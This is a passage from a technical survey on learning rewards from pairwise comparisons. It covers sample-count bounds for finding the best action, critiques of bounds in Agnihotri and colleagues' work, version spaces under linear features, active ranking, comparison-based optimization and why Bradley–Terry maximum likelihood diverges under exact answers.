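A direct count, which Agnihotri and colleagues do not make, gives a much smaller number. The learner succeeds exactly when each inferior action has lost at least once. The probability that some inferior action has not lost is at most the sum of the survival probabilities above, leaving out the best action. Since 1 − z ≤ e^(−z), each term is at most x^(k−1), where x = e^(−2N/K²). The sum is therefore below x + x² + x³ + …, which equals x/(1 − x). Requiring this to be at most ε gives

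N ≥ (K²/2) · ln(1 + 1/ε).

The bound no longer contains the factor ln K, and 1/ε now appears inside a logarithm. For a general μ, the same steps give N ≥ ln(1 + 1/ε)/(2μ_min²).

This result can't be improved much. Braverman, Mao and Weinberg (2016), in *Parallel Algorithms for Select and Partition with Noisy Comparisons*, point out that a method can place an item on the right side of a cutoff only if the item has been compared with something between itself and the cutoff. At the top of the ranking, this means the best action must be compared with the second-best. Otherwise, swapping their rewards changes none of the answers, and no rule can tell which is better. The probability that the two are never compared is (1 − 2/K²)^N, which sets a minimum N for any method that has to be certain of its answer.

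| K | ε | Best meets second-best (floor) | Direct count | All pairs seen (union bound) | Lemma A.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 149 | 153 | 337 | 4,605 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 228 | 231 | 417 | 23,026 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 14,978 | 15,223 | 57,509 | 921,034 |

The direct count is within 3 percent of the floor in every row, while the lemma's bound is 30 to 100 times as large. A developer who relied on the lemma would greatly overestimate how many comparisons it takes to find the best of ten actions. The number needed does grow with K², though, because a random pair contains the two best actions with probability 2/K². If μ isn't uniform, the number depends on how often the data source produces those two. When each of them makes up 1 percent of the draws, the learner again needs almost 15,000 comparisons, no matter how few other actions there are.

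The number of comparisons grows quadratically because they are fixed in advance. Braverman and colleagues study the related task of splitting n items into a top half and a bottom half with exact answers. A method that makes dn comparisons in a single round misplaces on the order of n/d items, so reducing the errors to less than one takes on the order of n² comparisons. With four rounds, each of which can depend on earlier answers, a number of comparisons proportional to n is enough. A learner who needed only the best action and could choose each pair could compare the current winner with the next action, and so find the best of ten actions in nine comparisons.

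### Why noise calls for a looser set

A single wrong answer can remove the best action from the candidate set, and no later answer can restore it. Suppose K = 10, β = 1 and every other action has a reward 1 below the best. In 20 random comparisons, the best action loses at least once with probability 63 percent. Collecting more data raises this probability because it gives the best action more chances to lose.

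The main text of Agnihotri and colleagues' paper therefore uses a different set, which contains every action that has won at least once or does not appear in the dataset. This set excludes the best action only if that action appears and never wins. In the same example, the probability of this is between 4 and 5 percent and falls as N grows.

This looser set is a bad choice when the judge is exact, because a mediocre action qualifies by beating any worse one. In the running example, it contains A, B and D. With ten actions, its expected size falls to about 6.6 after ten comparisons, then rises to 7.3 after 20 and 9.0 after 153. With unlimited data, the never-lost set contains only the best action, while the looser set contains every action except the worst.

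The paper also counts how many noisy answers the learner needs. In the two-action case, it assumes a finite β and a judge who knows the true rewards (λ → ∞). Let Δ be the reward gap and Φ the probability, before any data, that the truly better action is better. The corollary says that the learner can name the better action with probability at least 1 − ε if

N > ln[(1/ε − 1)(1/Φ − 1)] / (βΔ).

This figure is too low, because the lemma behind it (A.1) assumes that all N labels agree. Each win for an action multiplies the odds in its favour by e^(βΔ), and the proof applies this factor N times. But each loss divides the odds by the same factor, so the final odds depend on the number of wins minus the number of losses. With β = 1, Δ = 1, ε = 0.05 and even starting odds, the formula gives three comparisons. Three labels all agree only 41 percent of the time, and a majority vote over three picks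 the wrong action 18 percent of the time. It takes 11 comparisons to bring the majority vote's error rate below 5 percent.

As β goes to infinity, the formula tends to zero, which Agnihotri and colleagues interpret as needing a single comparison. That conclusion is right, because the assumption that labels always agree holds for an exact judge.

Theorem 4.2 extends the result to K actions, again with finite β and λ → ∞. The learner can name the best action with probability at least 1 − ε if

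N > (ln K + (k_max − 1) ln ln K) / (μ_min² ε).

Here k_max is the largest number of looks that any pair needs, calculated from the two-action formula with the error allowance tightened from ε to ε/(2K²). The rest of the bound comes from a 1960 result by Donald Newman on collecting several copies of every coupon. The theorem uses the two-action formula's assumption of unanimous labels and the Markov step from Lemma A.2, so one part of the bound is too low and another is far too high.

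The bound also requires the learner to resolve every pair. With K = 10, ε = 0.05, β = 1, uniform sampling and even prior odds, it is about 17,000 comparisons if the smallest gap between any two actions is 1. If two poor actions differ by 0.01, it rises to about 1.4 million, although the order of those two doesn't affect which action is best. In the limit β → ∞, k_max goes to zero and the formula gives about 2,900 comparisons, fewer than the 4,605 of the noiseless lemma, because it allows less than one observation per pair. Both figures are far above the 153 of the direct count.

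Noise doesn't inherently require all of these extra comparisons. *Sorted Top-k in Rounds* (2019) gives a method that finds the top item from noisy answers in one round, using on the order of n² log(1/δ) comparisons for a failure probability of δ. This has the same form as the direct count for exact answers, so noise increases the number of comparisons by only a constant factor. However, the method chooses which pairs to compare and how often, which a learner with a fixed random dataset cannot do.

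### When there are too many actions to see

A language model can produce so many responses to a prompt that any dataset will contain only a tiny share of them. The candidate set therefore stays enormous, and a learner cannot realistically identify the single best action. It can still get a guarantee about the best action in its dataset.

Suppose the dataset contains n independent draws from some pool. Each draw misses the top fraction q of the pool with probability 1 − q, so the best of the n draws lies in that top fraction with probability

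1 − (1 − q)^n.

For n = 100 and q = 0.03, this is 0.952, so the best of 100 draws has about a 95 percent probability of being in the top 3 percent, whether the pool contains a thousand actions or infinitely many. Reaching the same probability takes 299 draws for the top 1 percent and 2,995 for the top 0.1 percent.

The guarantee is about rank within the pool that produced the draws. If a weak model wrote all the responses, the best of 100 is only among the best that the weak model tends to write. A high rank also doesn't imply a reward close to the maximum. If one response in a thousand solves a hard problem and the rest fail, 100 draws include a solution less than 10 percent of the time. The best response seen can therefore be a failed one, and exact comparisons don't show how much better a solution would be.

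The learner must also identify the best action it has seen. Fifty random comparisons contain 100 draws, and if all the actions are different, they leave 50 winners that have not been compared with one another. One of those winners is the best of the 100, but a winner chosen at random is only the better of two draws and has about a 6 percent chance of being in the top 3 percent. Finding the best of the 50 would take another 49 comparisons between winners.

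### Trying an unseen action or avoiding it

Whether a learner should act on the possibility that D is best depends on what it can do next. Suppose the four rewards in the running example are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the learner knows only that A beat B and C. A's expected reward is 3/4, because A has the largest of three such rewards, while D's is 1/2. A learner that has to make one final choice should take A.

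If the learner will choose many times, D is worth trying. Suppose one trial reveals whether D is better than A. Choosing D instead of A for that trial lowers the expected reward by 1/4. Afterwards the learner can use the best of all four actions, whose expected reward is 4/5, and gains an average of 1/20 per round over always choosing A. The trial raises the total expected reward if more than five rounds remain after it.

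This is why work on purely offline data tends to favour pessimistic rules, which avoid actions that the data cover poorly. *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) contrasts such rules with hybrid methods, which start from a fixed dataset and then keep trying actions. Agnihotri and colleagues work in the hybrid setting, so they can keep actions absent from the data as candidates. *Learning Across the Gap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses offline preferences to speed up a learner that later observes numerical rewards, and it reports tight regret bounds. In *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the learner's goal is instead to identify the best policy, regardless of how well it performs while exploring.

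### What the candidate set contributes to later learning

The hybrid method in Agnihotri and colleagues' original paper is warmPref-PS (preference-warmed posterior sampling). The learner starts with a Gaussian prior over the reward weights θ and updates it with the offline comparisons. In each of T later rounds, it samples one set of weights from its current posterior, takes the action that is best under those weights, observes a noisy reward for it and updates again. Simulations test a practical approximation of this procedure.

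The procedure picks each action with probability equal to the learner's current probability that it is the best. If the learner treats the comparisons as exact, this probability is zero for every action that has lost. The procedure therefore never picks an action outside the candidate set, even though it never computes that set.

Its performance measure is Bayesian regret, the total reward it is expected to lose over T rounds compared with taking the best action every time. Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning*, supply the main tool. They call a set (1 − ε)-informative if the dataset determines it and it contains the best action with probability at least 1 − ε. If S is the set's expected size and C bounds the expected range of rewards, the regret is at most

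√(T · S · (ln S + ε ln(K/ε))) + C·T·ε.

The square-root term accounts for exploring within the set, and the last term covers the case where the best action is outside it. Without any data, the set must contain all K actions and the bound becomes √(T·K·ln K), which is 48 for K = 10 and T = 100.

Exact comparisons and the never-lost set fit this theorem well. The best action never loses, so ε = 0 and the bound reduces to √(T·S·ln S). With the expected sizes in the earlier table, it falls from 48 to about 17 after 20 comparisons and to about 2 after 153. Agnihotri and colleagues do not do this calculation. Their regret bound, Theorem 4.6, has to cover noisy judges as well, so it uses the looser set:

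√(T · f₂ · (ln f₂ + f₁ ln(K/f₁))) + 2√(2 ln K) · T · (f̃₁ + 1/T).

In this formula, f₂ is meant to bound the size of the looser set, and f₁ = f̃₁ + 1/T is meant to bound the chance that the set misses the best action. The paper concludes that regret stays constant when the dataset is very large and comes from a near-optimal judge. Agnihotri's doctoral dissertation, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), repeats the theorem and the conclusion unchanged.

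The stated bound doesn't support that conclusion. The main part of f₂ is K² · (ln(Tβ)/β)², capped at K. With the default settings in the paper's experiments (ten actions, 100 rounds, 20 comparisons and β = 10), f₂ reaches the cap. The whole bound is then about 60, worse than the 48 that holds with no data. At β = 100, f₂ is about 0.87, which is too small for a set that always contains at least one action. As β goes to infinity, f₂ tends to 2/T, and the number under the square root becomes negative when there are many rounds. The looser set actually contains about 7.3 of the ten actions after 20 exact comparisons.

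The mismatch arises because the argument was made for a different kind of data. In the setting of Hao and colleagues, an expert picks each action from the full list, so a good expert's dataset contains mostly good actions, and their bound on the number of distinct actions in it tends to about one. In preference data, the sampling distribution determines which actions appear, regardless of quality, and even a perfectly consistent judge prefers a poor action to a worse one.

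The proof of the error probability f₁ has problems too. It multiplies the best action's chance of losing over all N comparisons, but under uniform sampling the best action takes part in only about 2N/K of them. It also counts the best action's absence from the data as a failure, but the set includes absent actions by construction.

With exact comparisons, it is still true that enough data keeps regret low, and we can prove this by counting the actions that have never lost a comparison. After (K²/2) ln T random comparisons, the expected number of suboptimal actions among them is below 1/(T − 1), which keeps Hao and colleagues' regret bound close to 1. For ten actions and 100 rounds, this takes about 230 comparisons.

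## Geometric proofs: what shared features reveal about actions never compared

The counting proofs treat actions as unrelated, so no dataset can rule out an action that it doesn't contain. When actions share features, a dataset can rule out such actions. Suppose the learner knows d numbers, φ(a), that describe each action a, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, r(a) = θ·φ(a). The learner doesn't know the weights θ, but each comparison narrows them down. The weights determine the reward of every action, including actions the judge never saw.

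If A beats B, then θ·(φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0. The weights that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Each new answer rules out the weights on the wrong side of another boundary. The version space is the set of weights that agree with every answer so far. It is a cone because multiplying θ by a positive number never changes an answer.

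### An example with two features

Suppose an exact judge prefers (1,0) to (0,1), and (0,1) to (0,0). These answers mean that θ₁ > θ₂ > 0. If we draw θ as an arrow from the origin, the version space is the wedge of directions between 0 and 45 degrees.

The action (1,1) appears in neither comparison, but its reward is θ₁ + θ₂, which is more than θ₁ because θ₂ is positive. The learner can therefore be certain that (1,1) is better than all three actions the judge saw.

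The answers don't determine whether (1,1) is better than (2,−1), which has reward 2θ₁ − θ₂. The weights θ = (3,2) and θ = (3,1) both fit the data, but the first gives the two actions rewards of 5 and 4, while the second gives them 4 and 5. The action (1,1) is better exactly when 2θ₂ > θ₁, so the judge can settle the question without seeing either action, by comparing (1,0) with (0,2). If (0,2) wins, (1,1) is better and the wedge narrows to the directions between 26.6 and 45 degrees.

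Farkas' lemma, a classical result on linear inequalities, gives the general rule. Subtracting the loser's features from the winner's in each recorded answer yields the differences (1,−1) and (0,1) here. The data imply that X beats Y exactly when φ(X) − φ(Y) is a sum of non-negative multiples of these differences. For (1,1) against (0,0), the sum is (1,1) = (1,−1) + 2·(0,1), so (1,1) must win. For (1,1) against (2,−1), it is (−1,2) = (0,1) − (1,−1), where the multiple of (1,−1) is negative. Reversing the pair makes the multiple of (0,1) negative instead, so the data don't determine the winner.

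Features can rule out an action as the single best before the judge makes any comparisons. The action (0.3, 0.3) is a weighted average of (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0), so its reward is the same weighted average of their rewards and can't be higher than all three.

In the counting proofs, actions are unrelated. This is the special case where each action has its own feature, equal to 1 for that action and 0 for all others. No recorded difference then involves D's feature, so the data do not determine any comparison with D.

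### How much of θ the answers recover

Exact answers never reveal the length of θ, but unlimited comparisons shrink the cone to a single ray if the differences between actions point in every direction. The learner then knows how large each reward gap is relative to the others, which exact comparisons of unrelated actions can't show.

A finite list of actions gives only finitely many boundaries, so a cone remains. Comparing all ten pairs of the five actions (1,0), (0,1), (0,0), (1,1) and (2,−1) leaves a wedge at least 18 degrees wide. These comparisons rank those five, but a sixth action could differ from one of them in a direction that leaves the order of those two undetermined.

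All these inferences assume that the reward is linear in the known features. Suppose two seasonings each improve a dish but spoil it together. An exact judge prefers (1,0) and (0,1) to (0,0), and the learner concludes with certainty that (1,1) is better still. If the judge later compares (1,1) with (0,0), no θ fits all the answers, so the version space becomes empty, which shows that the model is wrong. Without that comparison, the data don't reveal the error.

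Exact answers can also be insufficient when no available decision rule is right everywhere, because they don't show which mistake is worse, as in the earlier example with two prompts. In *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities*, Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues (2021) address this by asking about several situations at once, for example whether it is better to be right in one situation and wrong in another, or the reverse. When each question adds up utilities over k situations, the part of the loss caused by not knowing the utilities shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The method needs on the order of n log k exact answers for n sampled situations. However, people find such questions harder, and Bhatia and colleagues warn that their answers may become less reliable as k grows.

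### Predicting answers and estimating weights

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, distinguish between using the version space to predict which action is better in a new pair drawn from the same distribution as the data and using it to estimate θ itself. They assume that features lie between 0 and 1 and that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, which fixes the scale. In the table, ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it.

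| Goal | Pairs | Exact answers | Noisy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict new answers | Random | On the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε comparisons | Exponential in 1/ε for some distributions; polynomial if near-ties are rare |
| Predict new answers | Chosen by the learner | Efficient methods exist | Efficient methods exist if near-ties are rare |
| Estimate the weights | Random | Impossible for some distributions | On the order of d/ε² under Bradley–Terry noise, if the pairs are varied |
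| Estimate the weights | Chosen by the learner | On the order of d log(√d/ε) comparisons | The same questions, with repeats and a majority vote |

The top left result means that after n random comparisons, the share of new pairs the learner gets wrong is on the order of d/n. Ge and colleagues take it from the theory of learning half-spaces. An argument by Vladimir Vapnik explains this rate. Suppose the learner chooses the shortest θ for which every winner scores at least 1 more than its loser. At most d of the comparisons determine this θ, and deleting any other leaves it unchanged. Suppose we then draw n + 1 random comparisons and hold one out. If it isn't one of the at most d that determine θ for the full set, the learner finds the same θ without it and predicts its answer correctly. The probability of a mistake is therefore at most d/(n + 1). With ten features and 1,000 comparisons, it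 is below 1 percent.

The argument works only because the held-out pair comes from the same distribution as the rest. If another distribution produces each kind of pair at most c times as often as the original, the error is at most c times as large. There is no such limit when the new distribution includes pairs that never occur in the original.

Ge and colleagues construct an extreme case in which one action in every pair scores higher than the other on all features. Since no weight is negative, the higher-scoring action always wins. A learner can predict these answers perfectly without any data, but even unlimited data would reveal nothing about θ. The weights (1,0) and (0,1) both fit every answer, and no estimate lies within 0.7 of both. The learner therefore couldn't tell which of two actions is preferred when each scores higher on a different feature.

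### Noise makes prediction harder but can help estimate the weights

Prediction can require many more answers if the judge is noisy. Ge and colleagues prove this with a dataset that repeats one pair of actions with almost the same reward. An exact judge settles the pair with one answer, but a noisy judge is right with probability 1/2 + t for some tiny t, so a majority vote needs on the order of 1/t² answers. The proof sets t = e^(−1/ε), which makes the number of answers grow exponentially in 1/ε. But t can be arbitrarily small, so the same argument shows that no finite number of answers is enough for every distribution.

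This result exaggerates the practical problem because it counts every wrong prediction equally, even though misordering two nearly equal actions does almost no harm. Ge and colleagues also show that the problem disappears if the features are spread out enough to make near-ties rare. The number of comparisons needed is then polynomial in d and 1/ε under both Bradley–Terry noise and the similar Thurstone model, which uses Gaussian errors.

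Noise can help a learner estimate the weights. Suppose one action scores 0.5 higher than another on the first feature and 0.1 higher on the second. An exact judge always prefers it, whether θ = (1,0) or θ = (0,1), but a judge with β = 1 prefers it 62 percent of the time in the first case and 52 percent in the second. Ge and colleagues cite a result by Zhu and colleagues that a learner who knows the noise formula can use these win rates to estimate θ with an error proportional to √(d/n), provided the pairs differ in every direction.

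Their impossibility result for exact answers applies only to some distributions. If the pairs are varied, exact answers locate θ faster than noisy ones. In the plane, we can represent θ by a direction on a circle. Suppose each random comparison cuts the circle along a line through its centre at a uniformly random angle. After n cuts, the arc that still contains the true direction has an expected length of

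2π/(n + 1).

Treating opposite directions as the same point turns the circle into a loop of length π. The n cuts and the true direction divide this loop into n + 1 gaps with an average length of π/(n + 1). The arc of directions consistent with the answers consists of the two gaps next to the true direction, so after 20 cuts it averages about 0.30 radians, or 17 degrees. A new random comparison cuts this arc with probability 2/21, so the first 20 answers settle about 90 percent of new pairs.

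A learner who chooses each comparison can halve the arc every time. After 20 comparisons, the arc is 2π/2²⁰ radians long, or about 6 millionths of a radian. Narrowing it that far with random comparisons would take about a million of them.

Ge and colleagues' method for chosen pairs applies this halving to d features, narrowing the version space along one axis at a time. With ten features and a permitted error of 0.01, it needs about 72 exact answers. With a noisy judge, the learner repeats each question and takes a majority vote. If the vote is too close to call, the learner concludes that θ lies near that boundary and moves on to the next axis. The last cuts involve reward gaps of about 0.003, so at β = 1 a single question can take on the order of a million repeats.

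The method also requires the learner to create two actions whose features differ in exactly the right way. This is easy if an action is a list of numbers, but if it is a response to a prompt, nobody can reliably write one with prescribed features. Ge and colleagues mention the objection that such artificial questions are hard to interpret, and reply that researchers have generated useful artificial examples for text classification.

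### Recovering a preference without assuming linearity

Economists have studied the same problem for much more general preferences. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, consider an experimenter who offers a subject a growing series of choices between two alternatives. The subject always follows a fixed preference, and at each stage the experimenter adopts any preference that fits all the choices so far. Given mild technical assumptions about the space of alternatives, three conditions guarantee that the adopted preferences converge to the true one, no matter which fitting preference the experimenter picks at each stage.

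1. The experiment has to be exhaustive. The alternatives it uses come arbitrarily close to every possible alternative, and every pair of them eventually comes up.
2. All preferences under consideration have to be locally strict. If x is at least as good as y, then there are alternatives arbitrarily close to x and y of which the one near x is strictly better. This excludes a subject who is indifferent across a whole region. Total indifference would fit any data, since an indifferent subject could have chosen either alternative.
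3. The set of preferences under consideration has to be closed, so a sequence of preferences from the set can't converge to one outside it.

Chambers and colleagues show that recovery fails without the last condition. Suppose the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1, the subject prefers larger numbers, and the experimenter never offers 0. After any finite number of choices, there is a smallest number that the experimenter has offered. Consider a utility function that equals 1 at the alternative 0, falls to zero before the smallest offered number, and then rises to 1 at the alternative 1. It fits every choice, but it ranks 0 level with the best alternative. As the experiment grows, the dip can move closer to 0 without disappearing, so the experimenter may never learn that 0 is the worst alternative. The number 0 is in the same position as action D, even though the subject has ranked alternatives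 arbitrarily close to it.

Restricting the set of preferences removes such cases. One example is a closed set of expected-utility preferences, in which the value of a lottery is a weighted sum of its prize probabilities. This is the linear reward model with probabilities as features. Comparisons within one small region of lotteries are enough, because a linear preference has the same direction everywhere. Another example is a suitable set of preferences for having more of every good. These preferences can change direction in any region, so the experiment has to sample everywhere.

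The theorem is about preferences, which contain only an order. An earlier paper, *Preference Identification* (2018), points out that any fitted preference converges to the truth, while fitted utility functions are known to converge only if they are carefully selected. *Recovering utility* (2023) proves a companion theorem with a weaker condition on monotonicity, but it requires the fitted preference to match the choices perfectly rather than merely be compatible with them.

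Chambers and colleagues also allow the subject to make mistakes. The experimenter then adopts the preference that contradicts the fewest choices. This estimate still converges if, in every pair where the subject strictly prefers one option, the subject is more likely to choose that option than the other. The experimenter doesn't need to know the error rates, so this method is more robust than one that relies on the Bradley–Terry formula.

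Their bound on the number of choices is much larger than necessary for an exact judge. With three prizes, the normalised utilities lie on a circle, as in the arc calculation. If the subject's error rate stays below some fixed value less than one half, which includes the exact case, the bound is proportional to 1/η¹⁶, where η is the permitted distance from the true utilities. Halving η therefore multiplies the bound by 65,536, whereas the arc calculation shows that with exact answers it only about doubles the number of random choices needed.

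### Choosing pairs from a fixed list

Usually the learner can only compare actions from a fixed list of K. Without features, finding the best action takes K − 1 exact comparisons, as in the earlier case of ten actions. Ranking the whole list takes at least log₂(K!) comparisons, because there are K! possible orders and each answer can at best halve the number that remain.

Features make most of those orders impossible. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, study a judge who prefers whichever action is closer to an unknown ideal point in d-dimensional space. Under this model, which includes linear rewards as the case where the ideal point is very far away, the number of possible orders grows only like K^(2d). The table gives the number of orders for actions in the plane, using their formula for ideal points and a count of the boundary lines for linear rewards.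 It also gives the smallest number of answers that could distinguish all the orders.

| K | Orders without features | Answers | Orders with an ideal point | Answers | Orders with linear rewards | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 22 | 916 | 10 | 90 | 7 |
| 100 | about 10¹⁵⁸ | 525 | about 12 million | 24 | 9,900 | 14 |

For linear rewards in the plane, the learner can reach the minimum by always choosing a pair whose boundary splits the remaining orders in half. In higher dimensions, such a pair may not exist. In a simpler method from Jamieson and Nowak, the learner takes the actions in random order and compares each new one with those already ranked, asking the judge only when earlier answers don't settle the comparison. Once k actions are ranked, the probability that a given comparison is unsettled is on the order of d/k², so the k possible comparisons require about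 d/k questions. Summed over all K actions, the total is on the order of d log K. In simulations with 100 random points and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the method never required more than twice the theoretical minimum.

This is an average over the possible rankings. In some arrangements, even in the plane, there is a ranking where swapping any one of the K − 1 neighbouring pairs gives another possible ranking, and the learner has to check each of those pairs.

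Exact ranking takes far more comparisons when the pairs are chosen at random. In the linear example, two lines border each region of the plane, and each line corresponds to a pair of actions. The data identify the region only if they include both pairs. A random half of all pairs includes both about 25 percent of the time, and a random 90 percent includes both about 81 percent of the time. As the arc calculation showed, a learner who can tolerate a few misordered pairs needs far fewer comparisons.

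Jamieson and Nowak also tested a version of their method on human judgments of how similar 100 audio signals are, after placing the signals in two or three dimensions. In two dimensions, the method requested 14.5 percent of the comparisons, and its rankings disagreed with the human judgments on 31 percent of pairs, compared with 23 percent for the placement itself. In three dimensions, the corresponding figures were 18.5, 29 and 21 percent. Most of the error therefore came from describing the signals with so few features, and choosing different comparisons could not have removed it.

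### Inference dimension

How much a learner can gain by choosing its questions depends on how often some answers imply others. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) measure this with the inference dimension in *Active classification with comparison queries*. In their setting, the learner must sort n items into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It can ask for one item's label, which amounts to comparing that item with a fixed threshold, or ask which of two items is better.

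The inference dimension is the smallest number k such that, in any set of at least k items, at least one item's label can always be inferred from the answers about the others. If k is finite, the learner can find all n labels with on the order of k log k · log n questions. If the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable items is a line in the plane, k is 5. The learner can label a random sample of 30 items and use comparisons to find the item closest to the boundary on each side. Geometry then gives the labels of many other items, and the learner repeats this with the rest.

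In three or more dimensions, the inference dimension is infinite, and the learner may have to ask for every item's label. In Kane and colleagues' proof, the learner can also ask which of two items is closer to the boundary, which reveals the better item if both have the same label. They arrange n items so that n + 1 boundaries all give the same order of distance. One boundary makes every item unacceptable, and each of the others makes a single item acceptable. Since the order is the same in every case, the learner can distinguish them only by asking for labels.

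Such arrangements require extremely small differences between items. If no item is too close to the boundary, or if each item can be written with a limited number of digits, the number of questions is again roughly logarithmic in n. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) shows that weak conditions on the distribution of items also rule out such arrangements with high probability.

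These worst cases are consistent with the speed of Ge and colleagues' method, because its learner can create whatever pair it needs. A learner restricted to a fixed list may have no pair that splits the version space evenly.

### Comparisons over continuous actions

If an action is a point x in d-dimensional space, such as the settings of a machine, the learner can search for the best point by comparing nearby ones. This works even if the reward isn't linear overall, because any smooth function is nearly linear close up. Comparing x with a point a short distance h away in direction u shows whether the reward rises or falls in that direction. Each comparison therefore restricts the gradient, which points in the direction where the reward rises fastest, to a half-space.

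With exact answers, the learner can find the direction of the gradient to within ε using on the order of d log(1/ε) comparisons. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) proves that this many are necessary, up to logarithmic factors. The learner can then find a good step length by comparing points along the chosen direction, even though the answers don't reveal how steep the function is.

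For convex problems, where every local optimum is also a global one, knowing only the order of the values slows optimization very little. Methods that use exact function values need on the order of d√(LR²/ε) evaluations to come within ε of the best value. Here d is the number of dimensions, L limits how quickly the gradient changes, and R is the distance from the starting point to an optimum. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* shows that exact comparisons alone can match this number up to logarithmic factors. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, had already found that noisy comparisons and noisy function values lead to the same rate of convergence.

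The distance h matters more when answers are noisy. In Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, the judge compares two noisy measurements. Their theorem keeps h constant and bounds the average size of the gradient after T steps by something on the order of 1/√T plus two terms for the noise. But the proof also produces a term proportional to h, which doesn't shrink if h is constant. Without noise, setting h to 1/√T and the step size to 1/T recovers the rate. With noise, a smaller h increases one of the noise terms, because that term is divided by h.

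Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, work out what a Bradley–Terry-type judge reveals about the gradient. For a small gap Δ, the better point wins with probability close to 1/2 + βΔ/4. The win rates near x therefore reveal the gradient multiplied by β/4, which is enough to compare steepness between places. If β is unknown, the absolute steepness is too.

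Their method compares x with n nearby points in random directions and averages those directions, with the sign of each set by the answer. Random variation contributes a squared error of up to d²/(4h²n). Curvature adds an error proportional to h, or to h² if the curvature itself changes smoothly. The learner therefore needs on the order of d²/ε⁴ comparisons to reach an accuracy of ε, or d²/ε³ in the smoother case. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates. Halving ε multiplies the number of comparisons by 16, or by 8 in the smoother case. With an exact judge, the learner would need only on the order of d more comparisons to halve the error in the direction.

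The advantage reverses when each answer is about a random case, for example when a judge compares two versions of a language model by their responses to one random prompt. Chen and colleagues give an example with a single setting z and two equally likely prompts. In one problem, the prompts have losses 3z and −z, so the average is z and the learner should reduce z. In the other, the losses are z and −3z, so the average is −z and the learner should increase z. In both problems, an exact judge prefers a lower z on the first prompt and a higher z on the second, so the learner cannot work out from any number of exact answers whether to reduce or increase z.

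A Bradley–Terry judge with β = 1 who compares z = 0 with z = 0.1 prefers 0 in 52.5 percent of answers in the first problem and 47.5 percent in the second. With enough answers, the learner can find the right direction, but only if the judge is equally consistent on both prompts, since a higher β on one prompt would give that prompt too much weight. The learner also has to keep the individual answers. If it repeats every question and records only the majority verdict for each prompt, it turns the noisy judge into an exact one and again can't recover the direction.

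## Analysis of training: what likelihood-based methods do with exact comparisons

Many reward functions can agree with the same exact answers, but training a reward model produces only one of them. The standard method, maximum likelihood, looks for the scores that make the recorded answers most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula. If every answer is exact, no finite scores maximize this probability, so the result depends on how and when training stops.

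### Why the scores never settle

Suppose a dataset contains one comparison, in which A beat B. Let g be A's score minus B's score. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−g)), which is 0.69 at g = 0, 0.13 at g = 2 and 0.007 at g = 5. It keeps falling but never reaches zero. Gradient descent with small steps raises g at the rate 1/(1 + e^g). Starting from g = 0, this gives

g + e^g = t + 1,

where t is the number of steps times the step size. For large t, g is close to ln t, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to the gap.

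| Training time t | g after one exact answer | g after 9 wins in 10 | g after one exact answer, with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

When A wins only 9 of 10 comparisons, a large gap g makes the training loss on the single defeat very high. The total loss is smallest at g = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, where the predicted win rate is 9/10. If the judge has β = 1, this is also a reasonable estimate of the true reward gap.

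The last column adds a penalty of 0.005g² to the loss for one exact answer. This keeps the fitted gap finite, but its size does not reflect the size of the true gap. The fitted gap stops growing near 3.4 whether the true gap is 0.01 or 100, and a penalty one tenth as large moves that point to about 5.2.

### Ford's condition

In 1957, Lester Ford worked out when a finite fit exists for any number of actions. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, state his condition as the requirement that, however we split the actions into two groups, some action in the first group has beaten some action in the second. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives an equivalent condition, that the comparison graph is strongly connected, which means we can get from any action to any other by following arrows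 from winners to losers.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose no action in a group ever lost to an action outside it. Raising all the group's scores by the same amount doesn't change the gap between any two actions in the group or any two outside it. It widens the gaps between the group's members and the outside actions they beat, which lowers the loss. If the group was never compared with the other actions, the loss stays the same and the fit isn't unique.

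An exact judge's comparison graph has no cycles, because every arrow runs from a higher reward to a lower one. The best action in the dataset therefore never loses, so Ford's condition fails. The only exception is when actions tie and the judge labels ties at random. Tied actions can then beat each other and get finite gaps, but the gaps between unequal actions still grow without limit.

Bong and Rinaldo also ask how many noisy comparisons make a finite fit likely. Their answer depends on a matrix that weights each pair by its frequency times p(1 − p), the Fisher information from the earlier discussion of gaps, where p is the better action's probability of winning. For d actions and n comparisons, Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√d if the matrix's second-smallest eigenvalue is at least 2 ln d/n.

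With 100 actions, β = 1 and every pair compared equally often, about 69,000 comparisons are enough if the largest reward gap is 5, and about 10 million if it is 10. These numbers are conservative because the calculation treats every pair as if it had the largest gap. As β goes to infinity, p(1 − p) goes to zero for every unequal pair, and no number of comparisons meets the requirement.

We can also keep the fitted scores finite by limiting them to a fixed range, though Bong and Rinaldo point out that this requires knowing a suitable range in advance. If the limits are −5 and 5 and the dataset contains all three pairs among A, B and C, the fitted scores are 5, 0 and −5, so the limits again determine the gaps between them.

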